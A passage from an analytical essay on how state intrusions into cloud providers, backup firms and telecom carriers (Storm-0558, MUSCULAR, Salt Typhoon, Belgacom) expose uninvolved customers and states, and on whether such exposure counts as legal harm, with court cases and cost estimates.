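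In September 2023 Microsoft said that the most likely source of the stolen key was a *crash dump*, a file that records what a program was doing when it failed. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key and told the Board so in November, but it did not correct its public statement until March 2024. In the meantime, customers had reason to think that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw. The Board did not settle whether the intruders had taken other keys or sensitive data.

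The start date is uncertain as well. Microsoft put it at 15 May, but the Board heard that the intrusion might have begun earlier, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The security company Wiz found that the key could sign tokens for many applications besides email, though Microsoft was confident, from its logs and from tracking the group, that the intruders had used it only on Exchange Online. Customers could not confirm this independently, so even those that Storm-0558 had spared had to rely on Microsoft's assurance.

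The Board's criticism describes Microsoft as it was in 2023. Joyce (2024), a member of the Board, credited the company in *Cyber Safety Review Board* with significant efforts to replace outdated systems and improve its basic security.

### Tapping the links between data centres

American and British agencies have also collected data from inside cloud companies. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the NSA had secretly broken into the main links between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, under a programme called MUSCULAR. This let the agency collect data from hundreds of millions of accounts, many of them American. The article drew on interviews with officials and documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and was republished by The Tico Times as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013). An extract on the website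 of Statewatch, a civil-liberties group, describes the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, copying entire flows of data from the fibre-optic cables.

Cloud companies move customers' data between sites to keep copies and spread the workload. An intelligence agency that taps a cable between two sites can collect any customer's data that passes along it. If the data is unencrypted, passwords and barriers between tenants don't protect it, because the agency never has to sign in.

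According to IEEE Spectrum, one NSA document gave a total of more than 181 million records in 30 days, including text, audio, video and details of who had sent and received emails. That is about six million a day, though nobody can convert records into a number of people. The NSA filtered the traffic with search terms and did not keep everything. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, quotes a passage saying that the British operators let the NSA contribute 100,000 terms, and that even this many could not easily account for the volume. If all the records had come from those terms, each term would have had to produce about 60 a day on average. That would be a lot for one person's email address, but perhaps not for a broader term.

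MUSCULAR therefore copied data indiscriminately, though it was at least partly selective in what it kept. Storm-0558 chose particular mailboxes from the start and left the rest unopened. In this respect, the American and British programme was worse than the Chinese one. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google 'outraged' by NSA targeting of international data centers* adds that the secret American court that oversees intelligence collection had no oversight of MUSCULAR, because the interception happened outside the United States. The legal controls meant to distinguish American spying from other countries' were therefore weaker where foreign customers were most likely to be affected.

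Google's chief legal officer, David Drummond, said the company was "outraged" at how far the government had gone to intercept data from its private network, according to Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013). He said Google did not give any government access to its systems and had been extending encryption to more of its services and links, especially the links in the leaked NSA slide. Data tapped from an encrypted link is unreadable without the key. Google's customers could not have encrypted these links themselves, and before the leak they had no way of knowing that they needed this protection.

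### Customers' secrets in Microsoft's own email

Intruders can also endanger a provider's customers without entering the cloud that holds the customers' data. In late November 2023, Russian intruders began trying common passwords on many Microsoft accounts, and got into senior executives' email. Microsoft calls the group Midnight Blizzard, and the US government identifies it as the SVR, the Russian intelligence service behind the SolarWinds breach. Microsoft discovered the intrusion in January 2024. Redmond Magazine's *Midnight Blizzard Breach Hits Feds* (2024) reports that the company then saw no sign that anyone had entered customers' accounts.

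In March, Microsoft (2024) disclosed that the intruders had used information from the stolen emails to reach some of its source code and internal systems. It had found no evidence that they had compromised the systems it hosts for customers, but they were trying to use passwords and other secrets that customers had sent it by email.

In April, CISA's emergency directive *ED 24-02* called the theft of correspondence between agencies and Microsoft a "grave and unacceptable risk". It says the intruders were using the stolen details to gain, or try to gain, access to customers' systems, but does not say how often they succeeded. The directive required agencies to analyse the stolen emails and change any passwords or keys revealed in them.

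To do that, they first needed to know which emails the intruders had stolen. CISA said that it and Microsoft had notified all the affected federal agencies. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft promised to provide metadata, such as sender and date, to agencies whose stolen emails contained secrets. No emergency directive covered other customers. Security Affairs reported that Microsoft was still contacting customers about stolen emails in June.

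In the 2023 breach, Storm-0558 had a key that worked for every customer, whereas the secrets in Microsoft's email in this breach each belonged to a particular customer, who could make them useless by changing them. A customer that had never emailed Microsoft a secret was at much less risk. But those that had could act only after hearing from Microsoft, and each had to do its own cleanup.

### Backup companies and resellers

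Since late 2024, several intruders have reached customers of the large clouds through smaller companies that help manage those customers' accounts. Microsoft (2025) reported that a Chinese group it calls Silk Typhoon had stolen keys from companies that provide cloud applications, manage cloud data or control privileged accounts, and had used them to break into the systems of those companies' customers. Most of the known victims were state and local governments or IT firms. Microsoft had also seen this group using the Exchange flaws in January 2021.

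Companies that sell online services are useful to intruders, according to CrowdStrike, because they often need permission to open their customers' files or email and may use a single secret to prove their identity in every customer's tenant. CrowdStrike found that a group whose activity matches Silk Typhoon's had almost certainly obtained one such secret and used it to read customers' email. In another case the group entered a Microsoft reseller and took over a support account with full administrator rights in every customer's tenant. CrowdStrike describes the group using this access against one customer, so the other tenants may have been exposed but not entered.

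Commvault, which backs up customers' Microsoft 365 data, had a similar breach. On 20 February 2025 Microsoft began warning Commvault about a state-sponsored intruder, according to Commvault's *Notice*. Commvault found that the intruder might have taken some of the credentials its service uses to enter customers' accounts. It says nobody reached the backups. CISA's *Advisory Update on Cyber Threat Activity Targeting Commvault’s SaaS Cloud Application (Metallic)* (2025) warned that the breach might be part of a wider campaign against online software companies.

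Only a limited number of Commvault's customers could change these credentials themselves, and the rest had to wait for Commvault to do it. One of the safeguards CISA recommended, limiting where a credential can be used from, required an extra licence from Microsoft. Two years earlier, most of Storm-0558's victims had missed the intrusion because they had not paid for the log that would have shown it. The Board had since told cloud providers to stop charging extra for security logs.

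These reports may overlap. Help Net Security's *China-linked Murky Panda targets and moves laterally through cloud services* suggests that the unnamed software company in CrowdStrike's account could be Commvault. CrowdStrike has not confirmed this, and neither Commvault nor CISA named the state responsible, so the reports can't safely be counted as separate campaigns.

The largest recent case involves ConnectWise, which sells software to the IT firms that run other companies' systems. In October 2026 it discovered that intruders had taken over the identities its Cloud Backup service uses to enter customers' accounts. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the intruders used an AI security-testing tool to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' tenants, making 2,900 attempts a minute. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a group aligned with China. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that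 China opposes hacking and objects to "smears".

The Tribune's *China-aligned hackers used AI tool to target over 2,250 cloud environments worldwide* makes clear that the figure of 2,250 refers to attempts. Most of the group's attempts failed. Microsoft found signs of further activity in several customers' systems but has not published a total, and it warned that entry did not necessarily mean theft.

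Even so, the speed weakens a limit that protected bystanders in the SolarWinds campaign, where the intruders had to work by hand. *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (Burke, 2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that AI agents can work around the clock and try several routes at once. An intruder with such agents has less need to choose which tenants to enter. It is unclear whether Storm-0940 did choose, because no published figure shows how many tenants it could have entered with the stolen identities.

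ConnectWise took several services offline while it investigated, so even customers whose systems had not been breached lost access to their backups for days. The company said it had no sign that anyone had compromised the stored backups. Its chief executive, Manny Rivelo, warned that cutting off the stolen identities would not remove access that intruders had already set up inside customers' tenants, according to Hindustan Times' *IT firm ConnectWise hit by China-linked hackers in targeted global attack*. Each customer had to check for that separately. Revoking Microsoft's key in 2023 fixed the problem much more completely, because the intruders had mostly read mail and do not seem to have left other ways in.

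### Dividing up the provider's authority

In the comparison of one entry with many, an intruder spends effort *P* to enter the provider and *s* to pick out each wanted customer. A key that works for every customer brings *s* close to zero, because forging one more token takes almost no effort. Providers can raise *s* by giving each customer a separate key. An intruder who wants to reach ten customers then needs ten keys, and stealing them doesn't expose anyone else.

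The Board recommended this, along with replacing keys automatically and often, and recording every token issued so that the provider can reject forged ones. Oracle's cloud already requires each tenant to have its own pair of keys, and Google records as many of its tokens as it can. For resellers, CrowdStrike mentions a newer form of Microsoft's administrator rights that allows narrower permissions.

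Separate keys reduce the number of people exposed by a smaller theft, but a provider that can create and replace keys for every tenant still has authority over all of them. An intruder who gets far enough into the provider's control plane could use that authority too. The Board noted that at least one major provider already used each of the safeguards it recommended, so the number of bystanders exposed by a stolen key depends partly on decisions that providers make long before the theft.

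## Telecommunications intrusions and uninvolved states

Telephone and internet carriers are shared providers too, but an intrusion into a carrier also exposes people who have never been its customers. A carrier's record of a customer's call includes the other person's number, and that person may use a different carrier or live in another country.

This gives a carrier a wider view than its market share suggests. Suppose a carrier serves a fraction *p* of the people whom an outsider might call, and the outsider calls *n* of them, picked at random. The chance that the carrier has a record of at least one of these calls is

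1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a carrier serves a tenth of the population and someone who uses a different carrier calls 20 people at random, the chance that at least one of them is the first carrier's customer, which would put the caller in its records, is about 88 per cent. Real callers don't choose at random, and someone abroad with few contacts in the carrier's country would face a much lower chance. But using a different carrier doesn't guarantee that a person stays out of the first carrier's records.

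### What carriers hold

Intruders in a carrier's network may be able to learn who talks to whom, when and for how long, track subscribers' locations and read text messages, according to research by the security company Check Point described in Cybernews' *Chinese spies are hacking the services you rely on*. Carriers need *call records*, which list calls but not what was said, for billing. They keep these records for all their customers, including a great many people who have never interested an intelligence agency.

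Carriers also run *lawful-interception systems*, which let police and security agencies legally listen to a suspect's calls. A 1994 law requires American carriers to build their networks to allow this, and many other countries have similar laws, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025). These systems hold the wiretap requests, so a foreign intelligence service that reads them can find out which of its agents are under suspicion. It also sees the names of ordinary criminal suspects who have no connection to it.

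Carriers also have to connect to one another, or their customers couldn't call abroad or use their phones while travelling. In June 2022 CISA received a report it had commissioned, which described American telecommunications as being in a "perilous and untenable situation". One concern was that connections with foreign carriers could give attackers "trusted" access, according to CNA's *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. CISA withheld the report for four years, until it emerged in a lawsuit in 2026. Senator Ron Wyden argues that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to impose security standards and prevent the intrusions that followed.

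That may claim too much for the report. It identified SS7, an old set of rules that carriers use to route calls and texts between their networks, as one of the weaknesses. Two former officials told Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, that the intruders had not got into American carriers through SS7, though one said they had used it for some early reconnaissance. New standards would have stopped the intruders only if those standards had also addressed the weaknesses they used to get in.

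### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese group that broke into at least nine American carriers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. Brett Leatherman, who heads the FBI's cyber division, dates the intrusions to 2019 or earlier. The main official account, NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), gives 2021 or earlier. Agencies from 13 countries issued this advisory together, and it covers activity that only partly overlaps with what companies call Salt Typhoon, so the two dates don't necessarily conflict. By either date, the intrusions had gone on for years before American officials discovered them in 2024.

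The intruders had considerable success exploiting publicly known flaws. Some dated from 2018, and many carriers had never installed the available patches. When the agencies wrote the advisory, they had not seen the group use any zero-day flaw. The carriers were therefore better able to protect themselves than the owners of Exchange servers in early 2021, who had no patch to install when the break-ins began. The carriers' customers could not fix the routers and had no way of knowing they were unpatched.

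Leatherman said in a Washington Post interview, carried in Daily Herald's *FBI warns Chinese hacking campaign has expanded, reaching 80 countries*, that the intruders took call records and some law-enforcement directives. These let them work out who was calling whom and whom the United States suspected of spying. American officials have also said that they stole audio of telephone calls. Neuberger said that the group had recorded conversations of "very senior" political figures, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*. Its targets included Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, and JD Vance. Digital Watch's *FBI says China’s Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans’ data* reports that over 100 current and former officials were among the targets.

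By these accounts, the group was fairly selective about the conversations it recorded and much less selective about call records. Neuberger has also said that it could locate millions of people and record calls at will. Those millions were exposed to surveillance, but nobody has published a figure for how many people the group actually tracked or overheard.

The intruders also used the carriers to reach other networks. According to the advisory, they concentrated on the large routers that carry traffic across a provider's network and on those that connect the provider to its customers. They then moved into other networks through trusted connections, including direct links between providers. They might break into a router "regardless of who owns" it, because even if the owner was of no interest to them, the device could lead to someone who was. In the SolarWinds campaign, the intruders mostly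 left organisations of no interest alone after the first contact, but here they could use a bystander's equipment against others.

Early in 2024 the group also stole configuration files belonging to American critical infrastructure and government bodies, including at least two state agencies. The theft is a lasting problem for the files' owners, because the files describe how a network is set up and can help an intruder return to it. Investigators also found that the group had spent almost a year inside the network of a state's National Guard.

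American officials have disagreed about whether the intruders are gone. In a 2025 interview in CyberScoop's *Top FBI cyber official*, Leatherman called them "largely contained" and "dormant" in the carriers' networks. In August he told the Washington Post that the threat continued and that the intruders had hidden ways back in. In January 2026 the Financial Times reported that the group had reached email systems used by staff of several House committees, though it was unclear whether anyone had read the emails.

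### Where "200 companies" and "80 countries" come from

CISA (2025) and its partners released the advisory on 27 August 2025. Newspapers reported totals from interviews that Leatherman gave that day, and these totals have since been repeated in conflicting forms. The advisory's summary names only the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, followed by "other areas globally".

The Washington Post's version was at least 200 American organisations and 80 countries. Defense One reported that the group had targeted some 80 nations, and that the FBI had notified at least 600 organisations of the group's interest in their systems. Other outlets then ran the numbers together:

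- SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) has more than 200 American companies spread across 80 countries.
- Nusca (2025), in *‘Salt Typhoon’ hacking campaign spreads across the globe*, has "hundreds of U.S. companies and organizations in more than 80 countries", which a reader could take either way.
- Cybersecurity Italia's *Salt Typhoon, rischi per le Telco globali e competizione cyber* treats 200 as the number of companies worldwide.
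- ITPro's *FBI warns 'indiscriminate' Salt Typhoon hacking campaign has hit organizations* has at least 60 organisations in 80 countries. That is fewer organisations than countries, so someone probably dropped a zero from 600.

The figure of 200 almost certainly refers to American organisations, since the Post got it directly from Leatherman and Digital Watch also reports the two numbers separately. The meaning of "80 countries" is less clear, because articles variously say that the group "targeted", "struck" or "affected" them. A country could be on the list because the intruders entered its main carrier, because they tried to and failed, or because they used one router there to reach a target elsewhere.

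The 600 are organisations the FBI warned. The group may never have entered some of them, and an unknown number are American, so subtracting 200 from 600 does not give the number of foreign victims. All of these figures are counts of organisations, not people, so a national carrier and a hotel company each count as one.

### Norway, Britain and Latin America

In February 2026 Norway's domestic security service, PST, confirmed that Salt Typhoon had broken into vulnerable network devices in Norwegian organisations. PST's *National Threat Assessment 2026* (2026) does not name the organisations or identify them as carriers. It adds that Chinese intruders use Norwegian routers and servers for operations against third countries, but does not tie this to Salt Typhoon. The owner of such a router has lost control of it, and an attack on another country may seem to come from Norway.

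The evidence about Britain is weaker. HNGN's *Chinese Hackers Reportedly Gain 'Full Access' to UK Telecoms* (2026) relays a claim from an unnamed source that the intrusion reached "right into the heart of Downing Street". The "full access" in its headline seems to come from an earlier remark by Neuberger, and the article doesn't make clear that she meant British networks. The 13-country advisory confirms activity of this kind in Britain, but its summary doesn't mention Downing Street.

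Since mid-2025 the group has turned to Latin America, which accounts for about 90 per cent of the recent activity ESET has seen from it. TechRadar's *China's Salt Typhoon spotted probing Latin American government* lists seven states (Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Panama, Peru and Venezuela) and Puerto Rico, a US territory. ESET suspects that China wants to know how governments in the region will respond to American pressure that threatens Chinese investments there. In November 2026 Check Point described three China-linked groups that shared a malware supplier and targeted carriers, governments and other organisations in 21 countries. That count covers different groups, so it shouldn't be added to the FBI's 80.

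China denies all of this. Its foreign ministry called the reports about British carriers "baseless". Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for its embassy in Washington, dismissed the story about congressional email as "unfounded speculation and accusations", according to TechRadar's *Congressional staff emails hacked as part of Salt Typhoon campaign*, which adds that China usually responds by calling the United States the biggest cyber-bully. The denials include no other explanation for what the investigators found, and agencies from 13 countries signed the attribution. The counter-accusation has more substance, as Belgium's experience with one of America's closest allies shows.

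### Belgacom

Belgacom, now called Proximus, is Belgium's largest carrier, and the Belgian state owns most of it. In June 2013, after trouble with an email server, its staff discovered that intruders had infected the company's internal systems. That September, Der Spiegel published documents from Edward Snowden showing that the intruders worked for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Britain and Belgium were both members of the European Union and NATO at the time.

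According to The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018), GCHQ took over the computers of three Belgacom engineers and then, during 2011, used their access to reach the most sensitive parts of the network, where it could collect mobile internet traffic and other communications. Belgacom at first said there was no sign of any effect on customers, which turned out to be wrong.

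Belgacom may have been useful to GCHQ for two reasons. Its subsidiary BICS carries calls and data between other companies' networks, including traffic to and from the Middle East, North Africa and South America. Belgacom's own customers included NATO, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the European Council. The Brussels Times' *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* reports that the main target was BICS, and that the aim seems to have been to intercept the communications of terrorist suspects and possibly of governments connected with them. Dawn's *Belgian probe implicates Britain in phone spying* (2018) cites a Belgian newspaper's report that GCHQ was interested in phone numbers from countries such as Syria and Yemen. If these accounts are right, most of the people whose communications GCHQ could reach, in Belgium and elsewhere, were third parties.

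In late August 2013 the malicious software deleted itself from Belgacom's machines within minutes, but Belgian investigators had already copied it. They could not fully decrypt the files where it stored its data, so they never established exactly what GCHQ had taken. They traced the stolen data to servers in India, the Netherlands, Indonesia and Romania, which the intruders had rented using false names and addresses in Germany and Denmark. The intrusion therefore involved six more countries, although renting a server under a false name does its owner much less harm than breaking into it.

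The investigation also met political obstacles. Europol, the EU's police agency, refused to help, saying it could not investigate a member state. Belgian prosecutors did not want to question Snowden in Russia for fear of offending the United States, whose help Belgium needed against terrorism. Britain refused to cooperate. According to the South China Morning Post, the prosecutors called this refusal "exceptional between EU states". The Brussels Times applies the same words to Britain's hiding the operation from Belgium.

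The prosecutors finished their report in 2018 and did not publish it. According to South China Morning Post's *British spies ‘hacked Belgian telecoms firm for minister’*, they concluded that the operation must have had approval at the highest levels of the British government, but found too little evidence to prosecute anyone. The Belgian government took the matter to its National Security Council. Sources close to the case had already told The Intercept to expect no sanctions, compensation or apology.

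Belgacom replaced thousands of computers and committed more than $55 million to better security, but people familiar with its internal inquiry told The Intercept (2015) that they believed parts of the software were still there. Belgium knew who the culprit was, owned a stake in the victim and spent five years on a criminal investigation, yet it could not hold the culprit accountable. A state with fewer investigators, or without a leak like Snowden's to identify the intruder, would probably have learned much less.

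### When a state counts as uninvolved

If GCHQ only wanted the calls of terrorist suspects in Yemen, and used Belgacom because BICS relayed those calls, then Belgium is neither intruder nor target and counts as uninvolved. Relaying the suspects' calls does not make Belgium a party to anything, because a carrier relays traffic automatically for anyone whose network connects to it, usually without knowing what is in it.

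The same reasoning must apply to China. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, August 2026) reported that congressional investigators had found that routes to servers used by Salt Typhoon passed through the network of a Chinese state-owned carrier. Because Salt Typhoon is itself linked to the Chinese state, this is a good reason to investigate further. But it doesn't by itself prove that the carrier helped the intruders, just as the Yemeni calls don't prove that Belgacom helped terrorists.

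If Belgium had consented to the operation, it would have been a participant rather than an uninvolved state. In 2016 Alexander De Croo, the Belgian minister responsible for telecoms, speculated that the country's own intelligence services might have agreed to it. The prosecutors found otherwise, according to The Brussels Times. Even with the services' agreement, Belgacom's customers would still have been third parties, because nobody had asked them.

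If GCHQ also wanted to read the European Commission's messages, the Commission would be a target, and the member states that confide in it, including Britain, would be exposed. Belgium would still be uninvolved, because the Commission belongs to the EU and only has its offices there. If GCHQ was interested in Belgian ministers too, then Belgium was a target and no longer counts as uninvolved, but the Belgian public were still third parties. Third parties are easiest to overlook in this situation, because a count of uninvolved states leaves out the population of every state whose officials were targeted. In the Salt Typhoon campaign, for example, the largest group of third parties may well be Americans.

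Peru and Honduras are not parties to the rivalry between China and the United States. But if ESET is right about the motive, Salt Typhoon broke into systems there to learn what their governments would do, which would make both states targets of the operation. Whether a state counts as uninvolved depends on the operation rather than the dispute, so counting the uninvolved states among the FBI's 80 countries would require knowing what the intruders wanted in each.

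An intelligence service that has copied bulk call records can decide later whose calls to look up, so someone who was uninvolved at the time can become a target without another intrusion. A Belgian engineer who is of no interest today may take a job at an embassy next year, and the service would already have a history of her calls. Her government could become a target in the same way.

### "Indiscriminate" or ordinary?

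American officials have called the Salt Typhoon campaign indiscriminate for two reasons. One is the amount of data the intruders went after in the carriers. Cynthia Kaiser, a senior FBI official, used the word in this sense in February 2025, according to CyberScoop's *Salt Typhoon telecom breach remarkable for its ‘indiscriminate’ targeting, FBI official says* (2025).

The advisory links the campaign to three Chinese companies that serve the army and the Ministry of State Security. Leatherman said in August that China had let the companies choose their own targets, and that they had broken into far too many organisations, including some in lodging and transport. He said this went "well outside the norms of cyberspace operations".

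There is a good case that the amount of data Salt Typhoon took was ordinary for an intelligence agency. An agency that identifies a suspect wants to know whom he called last year and whom those people called. It can't ask a foreign carrier without revealing its interest, and can't know in advance which records it will need, so it copies all of them. GCHQ collected communications from Belgacom, broke into companies that process international mobile-phone bills, such as Comfone in Switzerland, and helped the NSA copy traffic between data centres. Asked about Belgacom, GCHQ replied that its work is "authorised, necessary and proportionate".

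That reply is standard, and Britain has never publicly acknowledged the operation. A GCHQ document requires all the agency's hacking to be "U.K. deniable". The Belgacom case is therefore good evidence that a Western agency collects in bulk from carriers, but it does little to show that states accept the practice when others do it to them. Belgium's prime minister at the time called the intrusion a "violation", though a government might say that about any spying it discovers. The case does make Kaiser's complaint awkward, because the United States worked closely with the agency that had done something similar to an ally.

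Leatherman's complaint is more convincing, because GCHQ's operations against foreign organisations need approval from senior officials, and the most sensitive can require a minister's. But the presence of hotels among the victims doesn't prove that contractors were out of control. According to the advisory, data from carriers, hotels and transport companies can together help Chinese intelligence follow its targets' movements around the world. If so, an intelligence service could have had its own reasons for targeting the hotels.

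Norway's security service, PST, also reports that some Chinese contractors break into systems on their own initiative and then try to sell the access, so an intrusion may not reflect what Chinese intelligence wanted. For third parties, such sales matter more than how many records the first intruder copied, because a foreign intelligence service may never look at most of the people in a carrier's files, but someone who buys access to the carrier may be doing so to target them.

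## When exposure counts as harm and who pays for it

To most of the people in the call records that Salt Typhoon took, and to nearly all the recipients of SolarWinds' tampered update, a spy could say, "I could have read your data but didn't, so I did you no harm." The argument has some appeal, since people don't usually count a near miss as an injury. It rests on three premises:

1. The intruder did not read the bystander's data.
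2. The intrusion cost the bystander nothing in any other way.
3. A danger that never comes about is not a harm.

### A burglar with a master key

Suppose a burglar copies the master key to a block of 100 flats, enters the one where a diplomat lives, and photographs her papers. When the landlord finds out, the other 99 households have lost no property, and as far as anyone can tell, the burglar never opened their doors.

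An intruder can copy data without removing it, so bystanders to a computer intrusion can't be sure their data went unread just because nothing is missing. Federal agencies without adequate logs had this problem after the SolarWinds breach. Until someone investigates, a claim that the intruder did not read the data is usually a guess.

Even if the burglar did stay out, the copied key can harm the other households. The table separates five kinds of harm.

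| Kind of harm | In the block of flats | Must the burglar enter the flat? | Must the household find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-up cost | The household pays for a new lock | No | Yes |
| Loss of confidentiality | The burglar reads private papers | Yes | No |
| Raised risk of later misuse | He may come back, or sell the key | No | No |
| Loss of trust in the provider | The household no longer relies on the landlord | No | Yes |
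| Being in another's power | He can come in whenever he likes | No | No |

Of the five kinds of harm, only the loss of confidentiality depends on whether the intruder reads the bystander's data. An intruder who proves that he never read it has therefore addressed only that kind of harm.

It is reasonable to hold the burglar responsible for the cost of the new locks, provided the households don't spend far more than the danger justifies. Anyone who copies a master key can foresee that people will change their locks when they hear about it. The burglar might object that the households chose to spend the money and would have spent nothing if the landlord had kept quiet, but then the copied key would still open their doors.

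Risk and power are easy to confuse because both concern things that haven't happened. If this burglar cares only about diplomats, the risk to the family in flat 40 is close to zero, but their privacy still depends on what he happens to want. Political philosophers in the republican tradition call this *domination*. Their standard example is the slave of a kindly master, who may never be beaten but has no protection if the master's mood changes. An intruder's restraint lowers the risk to bystanders, but it doesn't reduce the intruder's power over them unless the intruder also gives up the access, as the SolarWinds intruders did for most recipients with their kill switch.

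Like a landlord, every cloud provider in effect holds a master key, so if being in someone's power is always a harm, customers suffer it from the day they sign up. A provider's access differs from an intruder's because customers agreed to it, the law limits how the provider may use it, and customers can leave. This distinction is weaker for the largest clouds, which many customers would struggle to leave. It is also very hard to put a value on power that isn't used, so being subject to it probably wouldn't support a claim for money by itself. But it does explain why people object to an intruder even when the intruder is careful.

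### Two courts on risk and fear

Courts have had to decide whether a risk that hasn't materialized can count as harm, because people often sue over mishandled data before anyone has misused it. The U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit agency that had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The agency had sent misleading reports on 1,853 of them to businesses, while the files on the other 6,332 stayed inside the company during the period at issue.

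The Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 could sue for damages in federal court. It compared the other files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. It also described a woman driving home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue if he crashes into her, but not if she gets home safely. People facing an imminent and substantial risk of harm may still ask a court to prevent the harm, but the Court found persuasive the argument that risk alone can't justify damages, because time will show whether the harm occurs.

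That reasoning fits traffic better than espionage. The woman knows the danger has passed once she arrives home, but an organisation whose systems a foreign service might have entered cannot know when it is safe, because the service can use stolen information years later without anyone tracing it to the intrusion.

The Court also remarked that defamation cases generally require that someone has read a document, not just processed it. If judges applied that test to spying, much of what the NSA and GCHQ copied from the links between data centres would not count as disclosed, since their staff could not have read it all. The test makes sense for defamation, where the injury comes from what readers think of the person. It fits spying less well, because an analyst can open a copy in an intelligence archive at any time and the data's owner can't get it back.

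By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, that fear of data misuse can in itself be damage under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. In 2019 hackers broke into the computers of Bulgaria's tax agency, and data on more than six million people appeared on the internet. One of them sued the agency for about €510. She didn't claim that anyone had misused her data, only that she feared they might, or that someone might blackmail, assault or even kidnap her. The Court held that the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness, and noted that the GDPR's own examples of damage include losing control of one's data. The claimant must still show that she suffered damage, and the national court must check that her fear is well founded in the circumstances.

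In the block of flats, the American ruling would give the 99 households nothing for the danger alone, while the European one might compensate them for their fear if the landlord had been careless with the key. In practice the two courts may be closer than this suggests, because the American plaintiffs had not shown that they even knew about the files, and the U.S. Supreme Court left open whether distress at a known risk could count. Neither court had to decide the case of a customer whom an intruder could have reached but ignored. That customer's fear would be much harder to justify than fear in the Bulgarian case, where the data was already public.

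An English case about misdirected letters is a closer match. In 2019 the administrator of the Sussex Police pension scheme posted more than 750 benefit statements to old addresses. They contained officers' dates of birth, national insurance numbers and salaries. About 100 came back unopened, but most were never recovered. A High Court judge allowed only the 14 claims in which someone had arguably opened and read the letter to proceed. He called the rest a "near miss" and compared those officers to a pedestrian almost hit by a lorry. But he accepted that a regulator might act against someone who leaves an unencrypted laptop on a train, even if it is returned untouched.

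In *Farley v Paymaster* (2025), the Court of Appeal overturned the judge's reasoning. It held that the 432 officers who appealed could allege a breach of data-protection law without proving that anyone had read their letters, and it saw no good reason to require a minimum level of seriousness. To get compensation, however, each officer would need a well-founded fear of misuse, which a lower court should assess case by case. One officer worried about information reaching "someone on the other side of the law", which he admitted was a remote possibility. Another's statement had gone to a house owned by the parents of a former partner with whom he had a history of money disputes. The second fear seems easier to defend, because it concerns a particular person with a reason to misuse the information.

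An exposed organisation without good logs is in much the same position as an officer whose letter never turned up. If judges applied the *Farley* test to a government's break-in at an email server, a dissident from that country would have a much stronger claim than a shopkeeper whose email was on the same server. But the test may change on appeal. *Data Breach* (2026), a post on a legal blog, reports that the officers' case received permission for a further appeal in December 2025 and that the UK Supreme Court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 October 2026.

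### What is known about the bill

In April 2021 the White House complained, among other things, that the SolarWinds campaign had placed an "undue burden" on its mostly private victims, who had to bear the unusually high cost of dealing with it. The statement did not include a figure for that cost. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Neuberger had not offered an estimate in February either.

In *U.S. Government Responds to SolarWinds Hack, Seeks to Establish New Norms*, the law firm Morrison Foerster interprets the sanctions on Russia as an attempt to establish a norm that espionage should not affect thousands of private computer systems or cause millions of dollars in mitigation costs. The firm advises companies on such incidents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It doesn't explain where "millions" comes from.

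No public total exists of what uninvolved parties spent. EuRepoC (2024), a database of cyber incidents, lists private victims mainly in North America, with others in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, but it covers only the 100 or so victims that the intruders exploited. For many of the other recipients, the main expense was probably staff time, which is hard to separate from the ordinary cost of running an IT department.

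If each of 18,000 exposed organisations spent $10,000 on checks, a figure invented for illustration, the total would be $180 million. The 109 organisations that the intruders are known to have exploited would pay about $1.1 million of that. The other 99.4 per cent would be paid by organisations that the intruders are not known to have exploited.

Exploited organisations would really spend much more than the others. The nine compromised federal agencies, for instance, had to clean up their networks and then have someone independent review the work, according to the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on the Administration's Response* (2021). If *N* organisations each spend *a* on checks, and the *k* exploited ones each spend a further *b*, the total is

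*Na* + *kb*.

With *b* at $1 million, the total rises to $289 million, and the bystanders still pay 62 per cent of it. A more selective intruder reduces *k*, the number of organisations exploited, but not *N*, the number exposed. Halving *k* would save about $55 million here, whereas halving *N* would save $90 million. An intruder who opens 18,000 networks therefore causes most of the expense even if they exploit very few of them.

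At the known odds of about one in 165, a $10,000 check is worth buying, on average, only if it would prevent a loss of more than about $1.65 million. A government ministry could easily lose that much, but a small firm with nothing secret probably would not, so many of these checks may have been a waste of money. In December 2020, however, nobody outside Russian intelligence knew the odds, and federal agencies had to act on CISA's order. Cybersecurity Dive expected part of the recovery spending to go on helping agencies see what was happening in their networks. They needed that ability anyway, so counting the whole $180 million would overstate the harm.

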